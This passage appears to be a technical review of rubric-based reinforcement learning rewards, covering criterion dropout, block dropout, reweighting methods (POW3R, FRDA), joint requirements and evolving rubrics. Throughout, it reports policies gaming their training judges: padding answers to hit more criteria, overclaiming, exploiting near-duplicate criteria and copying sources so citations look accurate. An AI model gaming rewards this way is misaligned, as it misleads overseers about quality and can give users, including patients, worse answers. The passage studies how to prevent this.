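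Such an experiment should include more than one family of models. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which completely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, almost as much as correct rewards did, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model's training data already included the test questions. Yang and colleagues trained only Qwen models, so their results can't show whether other families would respond to dropout in the same way.

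## Coverage and overlapping criteria

Dropping more criteria makes every shortcut less reliable, but it also leaves more of what makes an answer good out of the reward. How much it leaves out depends on how often the rubric repeats itself. If a mask drops $m$ of a rubric's $K$ criteria, the chance that it drops all $r$ criteria that state the same requirement is

$$\binom{K-r}{m-r}\Big/\binom{K}{m}$$

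When 6 of 12 criteria are dropped at random, a requirement stated in only one criterion is missing from the reward in 50% of draws. This falls to 23% if two criteria state the requirement and 9% if three do.

Repeating requirements therefore makes a draw more likely to cover all of them. If a 12-criterion rubric states each of four requirements three times, all four count in 64% of draws. If it states each of six requirements twice, all six count in only 7% of draws. Twelve different requirements can never all count at the same step.

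### Requirements stated only once

Dropout is worrying when a safety requirement, such as listing the warning signs of a clot, appears only once in a rubric. Most prompts came up only once in Yang and colleagues' main runs, so at a dropout fraction of 50%, such a requirement never counted on about half of the prompts that had one. A policy can still learn the general habit of listing warning signs from the other half, but it can't learn a warning that only one unusual case calls for if that requirement is dropped.

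A long rubric gives such a requirement little protection even without dropout. No criterion in the ankle rubric is worth more than 10 of its 228 points, so an answer that fails any one of them and satisfies the rest keeps at least 95.6% of the reward. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure this as "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria, although a panel of simulated experts judged which criteria were essential.

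Ordinary training already neglects aspects of quality that few criteria mention. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted RubricHub's chat criteria into five broad aspects, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each one during training. The total reward rose while scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. Random dropping doesn't correct this imbalance, because each aspect keeps the same share of the weight on average. In any draw, an aspect with one criterion is also much more likely to disappear than an aspect with ten.

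Yang and colleagues suggest exempting safety criteria from the mask. A stricter safeguard is a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero when an answer falls short on critical criteria. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, failing a single safety-critical criterion triggers the gate, and models often scored zero despite satisfying 10 of 11 criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the gate if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. A developer could apply a gate after the mask, since the judge grades every criterion anyway.

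If every answer in a group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A gate also gives a single verdict great influence, so it suits requirements that a judge rarely gets wrong. Many of *HealthCraft*'s safety criteria depend on whether the model placed a particular order, which a program can check in a log.

Short rubrics tend to repeat requirements less, so dropping criteria is more likely to remove a requirement entirely. At 50% dropout, a 30-criterion rubric that states ten requirements three times each loses about one requirement per draw, while an eight-criterion rubric that states each requirement once always loses four. The rule that every mask keeps at least three criteria helps only the shortest rubrics. With four criteria, the mask drops one instead of two. With three, it drops none, so dropout does nothing to discourage shortcuts on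 those rubrics.

### How much to drop

Yang and colleagues varied the dropout fraction in medicine with the 8-billion-parameter policy. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600 as percentages. Changes are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Dropout | Reference score | Change | Overclaim | Full-rubric reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.2 | – | 40.4 | 98.0 |
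| 20% | 28.7 | +0.6 | 39.5 | 97.7 |
| 30% | 29.2 | +1.0 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| 40% | 28.5 | +0.4 | 38.5 | 97.6 |
| 50% | 30.1 | +2.0 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| 60% | 27.7 | −0.5 | 37.8 | 97.3 |

Each run's best checkpoint scored between 30.6% and 31.5%, so the differences between runs arose after the peak. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss at 60% to coverage, reasoning that the remaining criteria no longer represent everything that makes an answer good.

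The scores are too noisy to confirm this. They span 2.4 points, while two runs with identical settings differed by 3.1 points in the one medical configuration that Yang and colleagues repeated. The gain at 40% was small compared with those at 30% and 50%, which looks like chance, since neither lost coverage nor weaker shortcuts would produce a dip there. The 60% run stopped early, so its average covers only steps 400 to 540. Scores were generally falling by then, so a complete run would probably have averaged slightly less.

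The coverage calculation doesn't predict a sudden change at 60% either. For a 30-criterion rubric, increasing the dropout fraction from 50% to 60% raises the chance of losing a requirement stated twice from 24% to 35%, and one stated three times from 11% to 20%. If coverage had become a serious problem, the full-rubric reward on the training prompts should have dropped, but it was only 0.7 points below the baseline. This is weak evidence against a coverage problem, because the training judge passes nearly everything late in training. Noise is another possible cause of the performance loss at 60%, since it keeps growing relative to an answer's lead as the dropout fraction rises.

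Overclaim shows a clearer trend, falling steadily as the fraction rises to 50% and staying below the baseline at every fraction. Xia and colleagues compared fractions of 30% and 50% using a 4-billion-parameter policy and a different training judge. Using 50% gave better scores on a chat test and GPQA-Diamond, while 30% gave better scores on ResearchQA and HealthBench, but no difference was larger than about one point. On this evidence, any fraction from 30% to 50% is a reasonable choice, and the best value is not yet known.

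### Why overlap weakens independent dropping

Repeating a requirement across several criteria makes it more likely to stay in the reward when the mask drops some of them, but it does the same for a shortcut that satisfies those criteria. If $r$ criteria always receive the same verdict and the mask drops each one independently with probability $f$, their shared reward disappears only with probability $f^r$. For three such criteria and $f = 0.5$, that probability is 1/8.

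RubricHub's rubrics are likely to contain such copies, because Li and colleagues merged redundant criteria before adding the harder ones and did not merge again. Yang and colleagues print one of these rubrics, for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. One requires the ages at which the injury becomes less common and then very rare, another requires an explanation of the decline after about age five, and the third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that gives the same ages as the first. A mask that drops eight of the 16 criteria removes all three in only 10% of draws.

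Overlap also distorts the reward when no criteria are dropped. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a case in which a worse answer scores higher because it earns credit for the same recommendation under several criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a doctor treating two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence. Its method filters out redundant criteria while generating a rubric, then chooses weights that account for the remaining correlations. With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

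Deleting duplicate criteria before training is hard to do well. *Rubricon* (2026) tried several ways of flagging duplicates with language models. Removing every criterion that any method flagged also removed distinct checks, while removing only those that all the methods flagged left duplicates behind. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) deliberately removes only exact copies. It generates criteria from several assigned roles, and when different roles independently produce similar criteria, that agreement may be a sign of importance.

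### How Block Dropout works

Block Dropout leaves every criterion in the rubric but drops similar ones together. Yang and colleagues build the blocks once, before training:

1. A small language model converts the text of each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The code links any two criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
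3. Criteria connected by links, directly or through other criteria, form a block.
4. If a block contains more than 40% of the rubric's criteria (or more than three, for short rubrics), the code splits it into single criteria.

At each training step, the code goes through the blocks in random order and drops whole blocks until it has removed the target share of the rubric's weight. It skips any block whose removal would leave fewer than three criteria. Dropping the last block can remove more than the target, but with a 50% target the kept weight still averages about half. All answers to a prompt share the same mask, as in ordinary Rubric Dropout, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

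The size limit guards against chains, in which one criterion resembles a second and the second resembles a third, but the first and third have little in common. Yang and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.62 because 0.60 often grouped criteria that shared only a broad topic. They didn't tune the threshold on training results. Aich and colleagues count two criteria as duplicates only at a similarity of 0.8 or more, though similarity scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

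The nursemaid's elbow rubric shows how rough the grouping can be. Its 16 criteria form five blocks. The three criteria on the upper age limit are in the same block, as intended, but one block combines a criterion on the typical age range with one requiring two medical terms to appear twice each. Two criteria that both ask for a peak between ages two and three are in different blocks, so dropping one block can leave a nearly identical criterion in the other.

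Text similarity can also fail to group criteria that a single habit satisfies. For example, the five wording and formatting criteria at the end of the ankle rubric share little text, so they may not form a block.

### What blocks do to the noise

Grouping changes how much the masks vary an answer's lead over its group. Yang and colleagues derive the variance, averaged over the answers in a group, for blocks that are each dropped independently with probability $f$:

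$$V_{\text{block}} = V_{\text{ind}} + 2f(1-f)\sum_b \sum_{k<l \text{ in } b} w_k w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, s_l)$$

$V_{\text{ind}}$ is the variance when the mask drops each criterion separately, and the covariance measures whether the same answers tend to pass both criteria. If the mask keeps or drops four criteria as one block, and each contributes 0.5 to an answer's lead, together they contribute either 2 or nothing. With a 50% chance of being dropped, this raises the variance from 0.25 to 1, the same as for a single criterion that contributes 2, so repeating a criterion no longer makes its reward steadier.

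The extra term is negative if answers that pass one criterion in a block tend to fail another, as might happen if one rewards brevity and the other completeness. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to set a cautious similarity threshold and limit block size.

Masking overlapping criteria together as a block also affects average advantages. Independent masking at 50% halves them when a group's answers differ on one criterion, but barely lowers them when the answers differ on five criteria with the same pattern of verdicts. If those five criteria form one block, average advantages again fall by about half. The block weakens a shortcut that earns credit from several near-duplicate criteria, but it weakens a real improvement just as much if the rubric describes that improvement in several similar ways.

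### How much of the reward survives a mask

Yang and colleagues measured this overlap by replaying masks on stored verdicts for 16 answers to each of eight science prompts. For each dropped criterion, they found the kept criterion whose verdicts correlated most strongly with those of the dropped one. The average of these correlations is the leakage, which is high if near-copies of the dropped criteria still count towards the reward.

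Among criteria whose verdicts varied within the group, leakage fell from 41% with independent masks to 7% with blocks. Yang and colleagues built these blocks from the verdicts, linking criteria with a correlation of at least 0.6, so strongly correlated criteria were in the same block by construction. Training used different blocks. The 7% is therefore an estimate, from a very small sample, of what nearly ideal blocks could achieve, and blocks based on text probably leak more.

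A related measure, the effective dropout rate, is the share of the reward's variance that the mask removes. It equals $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the masked reward and the full-rubric reward across a group's answers. Independent masks with a nominal rate of 50% had an effective rate of about 20%, so the kept half of a rubric ranked the answers much as the whole rubric did.

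Many criteria have no effect on the ranking. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases of a criterion applied to a group of eight answers while training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. In 25.19% of cases no answer met the criterion and in 35.69% every answer did, so 60.88% were inactive and cancelled out of the advantages. This share changed little during training. Larger groups, such as Yang and colleagues' groups of 16, should have somewhat fewer inactive criteria, because a single differing verdict makes a criterion active.

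Many of the criteria a mask removes therefore had no influence, but a random mask also drops half of the active criteria on average. If the active criteria's verdicts were uncorrelated, the mask would still remove about 50% of the variance, however many inactive criteria the rubric had. The effective rate is low because these verdicts are correlated. Suppose four criteria are active, with equal weights and equally variable verdicts, and the mask keeps two. It removes half the variance if the verdicts are uncorrelated, 20% if each pair has a correlation of 0.43, and none if they always agree.

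Inactive criteria matter more for coverage, because they effectively shorten the rubric. The rubrics in *RuACT*'s training run averaged nearly ten criteria, of which about four were active in a typical group. If a mask drops five of ten criteria, it keeps at most one of the four active ones in 26% of draws. The update for that prompt then depends on a single criterion, or there is no update. Keeping at least three criteria doesn't prevent this, since all three may be inactive.

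Yang and colleagues estimate that Block Dropout has an effective rate of about 30%. They multiplied the nominal 50% by one minus a broader measure of leakage, which was 40% with blocks and 77% with independent masks. The same formula would give independent masks a rate of about 12%, well below the measured 20%, so the estimate for blocks could be wrong by a similar amount.

### Block Dropout in training

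Yang and colleagues trained policies with Block Dropout at 50% and compared them with policies trained with independent dropping at the same rate. The table gives the differences in points over the last 200 steps.

| Policy size | Medicine: reference score | Science: reference score | Medicine: overclaim | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +0.8 | +1.5 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| 4B | +2.8 | +1.8 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
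| 1.7B | +1.9 | +2.2 | −3.4 | −2.7 |

Block Dropout scored higher than independent dropping in all six settings, but its largest gain, in medicine at 4 billion parameters, depends on which runs are compared. Yang and colleagues ran both methods twice in that setting. The table uses the later pair of runs, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropping 23.1%, a gain of 2.8 points. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 25.1% and independent dropping 26.2%, a loss of 1.1 points. Averaged over both pairs, Block Dropout leads by about 0.9 points.

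The other five comparisons used one run per method, and Block Dropout won all five. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 32, so it is fairly credible that Block Dropout is better. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since most of the gains are within the range of run-to-run variation.

Dropping criteria in blocks might help because it removes near-copies together, or simply because it removes more of the reward's variance. Yang and colleagues favour the first explanation. The 60% run in medicine is a rough check, because independent dropping would probably need a nominal rate slightly above 60% to remove 30% of the variance. That run scored below the baseline, while Block Dropout at 50% scored above it, which suggests that the choice of which criteria to drop matters. A better test would group criteria at random into blocks of the same sizes.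 If random blocks worked as well, similarity would not be the reason for the gain.

The results are also evidence against lost coverage as the explanation for the poor score at 60%. If a requirement is stated three times and the copies share a block, Block Dropout removes all three copies in about half of draws, compared with 20% for independent dropping at 60%. If losing whole requirements did much harm, Block Dropout should have done worse, at least on this test.

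An average score can still hide harm to a few important requirements. If criteria are dropped independently, a rubric's author can protect a safety requirement by stating it three times. Block Dropout removes that protection if the versions are similar enough to form a block, because it drops them together. A developer who wants the requirement to count at every step would have to exempt the whole block or enforce the requirement with a gate.

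## Rebalancing criteria, and an independent comparison

A developer can also keep every criterion in the reward and change how much each one counts. Researchers have compared two such methods, POW3R and FRDA, with random dropping. POW3R scored below the plain weighted sum. FRDA beat the weighted sum, and it also beat random dropping in most tests.

### Weighting criteria by disagreement

POW3R (Policy-Aware Rubric Reward), which Tyagi and colleagues published in May 2026, gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. Before any rubric training, they had two models answer 1,300 prompts. In a typical group, 17% to 26% of the criteria were satisfied by every answer, and another 20% to 33% were satisfied by none. These criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight, although they could not affect the update. The human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the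 answers differed on each criterion.

For each criterion, POW3R takes the share $p$ of the group's answers that pass and computes the standard deviation of the verdicts, $g = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ (plus a tiny constant). This is 0.5 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The method then multiplies the criterion's weight by

$$\alpha = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g}{\bar g}$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ over the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. A clip keeps $\alpha$ between 0.67 and 1.5. Each category gets an equal share of the reward, however many criteria it has. The factors also change slowly. They all start at 1, and after each pass through the training prompts they move a fifth of the way towards their newly calculated values.

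Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on HealthBench and on their own set of 10,000 prompts with images. The table gives test scores as percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Test and model | Before training | Weighted sum | Equal categories only | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
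| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Images, Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |

POW3R has the best score in every row and wins 24 of 30 comparisons when other image benchmarks and the rate of fully satisfied rubrics are included. Nearly half of its gain over the weighted sum comes from giving categories equal weight. Two small GPT-5.4 models gave the training verdicts and graded the tests, so the judges may share some errors.

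POW3R also reached given validation scores in 2.5 to 3.5 times fewer steps than the weighted sum. Part of that speed is hard to explain, because the factors stay at 1 during the first pass and POW3R should be identical to the equal-category reward until the pass ends. But with Qwen3-VL-4B, POW3R reached 46% by the first checkpoint, at step 83, while the equal-category run took 332 steps to reach the same score. At the batch size Tyagi and colleagues list, 83 steps cover at most a third of the 8,000 training prompts. Unless the factors change sooner than the formulas imply, the early lead must have another cause, possibly chance.

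### POW3R against random dropping

Yang and colleagues ran POW3R once, with the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The table compares that run to their runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout. All columns except the best checkpoint show averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training reward | Reference score | Best checkpoint | Judge gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 28.2 | 31.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
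| 50% dropout | 30.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| POW3R | 27.0 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 42.2 |

POW3R scored below the weighted sum at every evaluation in that period. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are the ones the policy is learning to exploit, so giving them more weight encourages the exploitation. The judge gap doesn't clearly support this. Overclaim rose, but the gap stayed the same because both judges scored POW3R's answers slightly lower, the training judge by about 1.3 points. The 1.2-point loss is also smaller than the 3.1-point difference between two identical runs in the same study.

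Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method. They left out the category balancing because RubricHub's criteria have no category labels, and they applied each factor immediately, without smoothing. The second change, or something like it, was necessary because their runs covered only about 1.3 passes through the training data, and the original factors would not have changed during the first pass. They knew the original method well, since Tyagi and Yunzhong He co-wrote both papers.

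Without categories, POW3R has a mild effect. Moving weight away from a criterion on which all answers score the same changes nothing, because GRPO cancels that criterion anyway. Only the relative weights of the other criteria matter. In a group of 16 answers, POW3R can change the ratio between two of those weights by a factor of at most about 1.5, whereas random dropping removes a criterion's influence entirely.

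Late in training, the simplified version often has no effect. When the answers satisfy nearly every criterion, $\bar g$ is so small that every contested criterion reaches the upper limit of 1.5, and multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. If Yang and colleagues treated the whole rubric as one category, this happens on every prompt where the group's average reward is above about 97%. The POW3R run averaged 97.7% over steps 400 to 600, so on many prompts the policy received the same advantages as it would have from the weighted sum. The method may have done its harm earlier, but we can't distinguish that from chance with a single run.

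Yazdani and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that POW3R amplifies judge errors. They flipped some of the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. On all four datasets and at every noise level, POW3R's advantages were further from the clean ones than the weighted sum's were. In medicine at the middle noise level, the cosine similarity was 0.44 for POW3R and 0.48 for the weighted sum. A random error makes the answers appear to differ on a criterion, and POW3R then gives that criterion more weight. The effect is small, though, and the test involved no training.

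When Yazdani and colleagues trained with POW3R, it scored an average of 0.9 points above the weighted sum across the four datasets. They used one run per method and reported the checkpoint with the best validation score, so their results would not show a late decline. On three of the datasets, the first pass ended around step 156, and the checkpoints they selected for the weighted sum and for their own method all came earlier. If the POW3R checkpoints did too, its adaptive factors had not yet changed on those datasets, and any difference there came from category balancing.

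### Balancing dimensions of quality

The second method also starts from category balancing. Xia and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Baidu, published it in October 2026. Its categories are broad aspects of quality, which they call dimensions. They had GPT-5.4 sort RubricHub's criteria into these dimensions. The five for chat are instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety.

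As the total rubric reward rose during ordinary training, the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on different dimensions tend to move together, which can hide a decline in one. Xia and colleagues therefore used Cholesky whitening, a statistical method, to isolate what was specific to each dimension. On this measure, factual reliability and communication style both fell. The policy was adding irrelevant or redundant points to satisfy more criteria, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, eventually declined. The dimensions that stagnated or fell had much less weight in the rubrics than those that rose.

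Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares the answers on each dimension separately. Let $r_{i,d}$ be the share of dimension $d$'s weight that answer $i$ satisfies, and let $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ be the group's mean and standard deviation on that dimension. FRDA computes

$$\hat A_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{d \in S} \hat A_{i,d}$$

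where $S$ is the set of dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, usually two to five. Standardising $R_i$ within the group gives the final advantage.

In the ankle example, suppose the criteria on the cause, self-care and physical therapy form one dimension, and those on the warning signs and the disclaimer form another. Each dimension is worth 20 points.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
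|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and care, standardised | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safety, standardised | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Advantage with FRDA** | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| **Advantage with the weighted sum** | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Training no longer reinforces answer B, which leaves out the warning signs. Averaging the two dimensions without standardising them would give the same advantages as the weighted sum, because each dimension already carries half the points. All four answers include the disclaimer, so they can differ on only half of the safety points, and standardising makes up for this narrower range.

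Xia and colleagues also tried the plain average on chat, where it scored 2.65 points below the weighted sum. They explain that a dimension with widely varying scores then dominates the reward. Tyagi and colleagues' equal-category reward uses the same formula, yet it beat the weighted sum in all six of their settings. The two studies used different categories, prompts and tests, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

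Standardising carries a risk because it makes FRDA more dependent than the weighted sum on the judge being accurate in dimensions with few criteria. If a dimension has one criterion and one answer in eight fails it, that answer ends up more than two and a half standard deviations below the mean on a dimension that counts as much as any other. A single wrong verdict could cause this.

### The comparison between FRDA and dropout

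Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps in each of three fields, using 6,400 RubricHub prompts per field, groups of eight answers and GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. Each step used 32 prompts, so each prompt came up about three times. With dropout, answers to the same prompt could therefore be rewarded on different criteria more often than in Yang and colleagues' main runs. The table gives the average score over steps 400 to 600, with the best checkpoint's score in brackets.

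| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.75 | 60.65 | 36.36 | 34.59 |
| Weighted sum | 67.41 (70.79) | 79.56 (79.97) | 40.71 (43.94) | 53.76 (55.21) |
| 30% dropout | 68.68 (72.35) | 81.76 (82.05) | 43.94 (46.46) | 55.54 (57.40) |
| 50% dropout | 69.54 (72.70) | 81.41 (81.80) | 44.95 (47.47) | 55.33 (57.38) |
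| FRDA | 72.46 (74.25) | 83.16 (83.47) | 49.70 (55.56) | 55.68 (56.77) |

Dropout beat the weighted sum by 1.3 to 4.2 points on all four benchmarks at both fractions. FRDA gained 5.05 points on Arena-Hard, 3.60 on ResearchQA, 8.99 on GPQA-Diamond and 1.92 on HealthBench.

Xia and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The two science benchmarks test the same policies, so there are three separate comparisons. If dropout had no effect, a result this consistent would occur one time in 27, as in Yang and colleagues' science experiments. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from an answer key, not a judge. However, the size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions and FRDA's best checkpoint is almost six points above its own late-training average.

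Yang and colleagues found a different pattern. In medicine, their best checkpoints were about equally good with and without dropout, and the runs diverged in quality afterwards. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised the best checkpoint's score on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.5 points, but did little to reduce the later decline. On HealthBench, the late-training average was below the best checkpoint's score by 1.5 points without dropout and by about 2 points with it.

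There was also less decline to prevent. On ResearchQA, the weighted-sum policy's late-training average was only 0.4 points below its peak, compared with more than 21 points for Yang and colleagues' policy of the same size. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues used an older training judge, gpt-4o-mini. The two teams also used different test questions and different numbers of training prompts.

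The higher peaks suggest that dropout does more than slow training down, because a policy that followed the same path more slowly would reach the same peak later. These results are therefore better evidence than Yang and colleagues' that dropout can improve the answers themselves. They provide little evidence about the judge gap or overclaim, because Xia and colleagues did not grade the answers with both a training judge and a reference judge.

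FRDA beat the better dropout run by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard, 1.4 on ResearchQA and 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond. On HealthBench it led by only 0.1 points, and its best checkpoint scored lower than the dropout run's. Xia and colleagues attribute the weaker HealthBench result to the medical rubrics, which spread their weight more evenly over the dimensions and so leave FRDA less to correct. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it comes from only three fields.

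Slow training probably doesn't explain FRDA's gains either, because the total rubric reward rose about as fast as with the weighted sum. FRDA's policy scored higher on conciseness criteria late in training, and its Arena-Hard answers were 12% to 30% shorter.

Nobody has combined FRDA with dropout, although Xia and colleagues suggest it. If dropout removes a random half of the criteria, a dimension with only one criterion would disappear about half the time, leaving FRDA nothing to balance there. Keeping at least one criterion from each dimension would avoid this.

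Balancing can't help with a quality that no criterion covers. For chat, Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model trained on preferences as an extra dimension, after removing the part of its score that the rubric dimensions already explained. This raised the late-training average on Arena-Hard to 79.58. The preference model alone reached 77.08, well above FRDA's 72.46. Arena-Hard compares whole answers, so it probably favours training on preferences.

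### Requirements that must hold together

FRDA still adds up points within each dimension, so it only partly addresses the trade-off between easy and important criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the decline in its medical runs to this trade-off. In its method, ProRubric, a model rewrites each rubric as two to five joint requirements before training. For a medical question, these might cover ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer earns a requirement's weight only if it meets every part of that requirement. Each requirement also has a failure clause naming a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

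With joint requirements, a policy gains much more by completing a nearly finished requirement than by picking up easy points from several. Suppose a requirement has five parts, and an answer meets each of the first four independently with a probability of 0.9. Meeting the fifth then earns the full weight 66% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, meeting the fifth earns the weight less than 1% of the time.

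In the experiment that edited an untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the weighted sum. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test, which the weighted sum did not penalise, lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points.

The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' consensus criteria, compared with 26.0 for the one trained with the weighted sum. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so ProRubric avoided about 38% of the loss seen with the weighted sum. ProRubric also did better on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, with 35.0 against 32.1, but slightly worse on both science tests. With 8 billion parameters, the consensus scores were 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

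*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not compare against random dropping. The two methods would be awkward to combine, because the judge gives only one verdict per joint requirement. Rubric Dropout keeps at least three items, so a mask could drop at most two joint requirements, and dropping even one would remove a large part of the rubric.

### Estimating quality from the verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a model from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$. An answer of quality $z_i$ satisfies criterion $k$ with probability

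$$P_{i,k} = \Phi\big(a_k(z_i - b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty passes half the time, and a higher discrimination makes the pass rate change more sharply around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text, and updates as training proceeds. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero.

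Two answers with equal points can therefore get different rewards. Other things being equal, passing a difficult criterion is stronger evidence of quality than passing an easy one. The method assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness.

With Qwen3.5-4B, it satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model it satisfied 0.2 points fewer, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 0.1 points more. Each result comes from one training run, so the benefit may not extend beyond the first model.

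In the runs where the judge graded only half of each rubric, the same model chose which criteria to grade. As a control, Yazdani and colleagues had the judge grade a random half instead. Compared with grading every criterion, this lowered the weighted sum's result by 2.3 points and their own method's by 1.6.

Training on a random half of the criteria with the weighted sum is close to 50% dropout, yet here it made results worse. If each answer had its own random half, the comparisons within a group would have been unfair, which could explain the loss. The experiment also left little visible over-optimisation for dropout to reduce. The training judge was GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, and choosing the best validation checkpoint hides most late decline. GPT-5.5 also graded the final tests, so exploiting its errors would have raised the reported score. Dropping criteria could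 therefore have hurt training without any visible benefit.

Yazdani and colleagues split rubrics in two at random and ranked the same answers by each half. When answers were scored by weighted sum, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.27 in medicine and 0.22 in science. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random half misses about 30% of the variance in the full reward, compared with the 20% that Yang and colleagues measured on eight science prompts. Ties lower tau, so 30% may be too high. But a random mask may also remove more of the reward when the judge grades each criterion separately, as GPT-5.5 did for Yazdani and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' judge graded all the criteria together, which can make verdicts more alike.

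## Rewriting criteria during training

Randomly dropping or reweighting criteria cannot penalise a harmful behaviour that no criterion covers. Several teams have instead used a language model to write new criteria during training, based on the policy's latest answers.

### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. They first released it in November 2025. Before training, a model searched the web for each question and wrote a first set of criteria from the documents it found. Those criteria stay in the rubric throughout, and each training step adds to them:

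1. The policy writes a group of answers, running its own searches for each one.
2. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the question, all the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria.
3. GPT-4.1 writes positive criteria for strengths and facts that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative criteria for faults it sees in the answers.
4. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy from the weighted total.
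5. The training code deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a fixed number from the top.

A negative criterion can catch, for example, answers that copy retrieved text word for word, which makes their citations look accurate. GPT-4.1 can also identify factual gaps, because its input includes the search results for every answer, while the policy writes each answer using only that answer's results.

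Deleting criteria in the last step doesn't affect the current update, but it also removes criteria that every answer fails, which may describe something the policy has yet to learn. The ranking, like POW3R, can also favour criteria on which the judge makes mistakes.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Evolving criteria account for a small part of that gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average over three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, though the difference grew during training. The choice of initial criteria mattered about as much. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average was 56.7 with criteria based on search results and 54.8 with one general rubric.

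The method did not need a strong model to write the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which the agent was trained, both wrote the criteria and served as judge, the average benchmark score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. The paper does not report a judge gap, but it does report that the runs with the highest training reward were not always the best on the benchmarks. One explanation Shao and colleagues suggest is that the policy learned preferences specific to the training judge.

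### Criteria from pairs of answers

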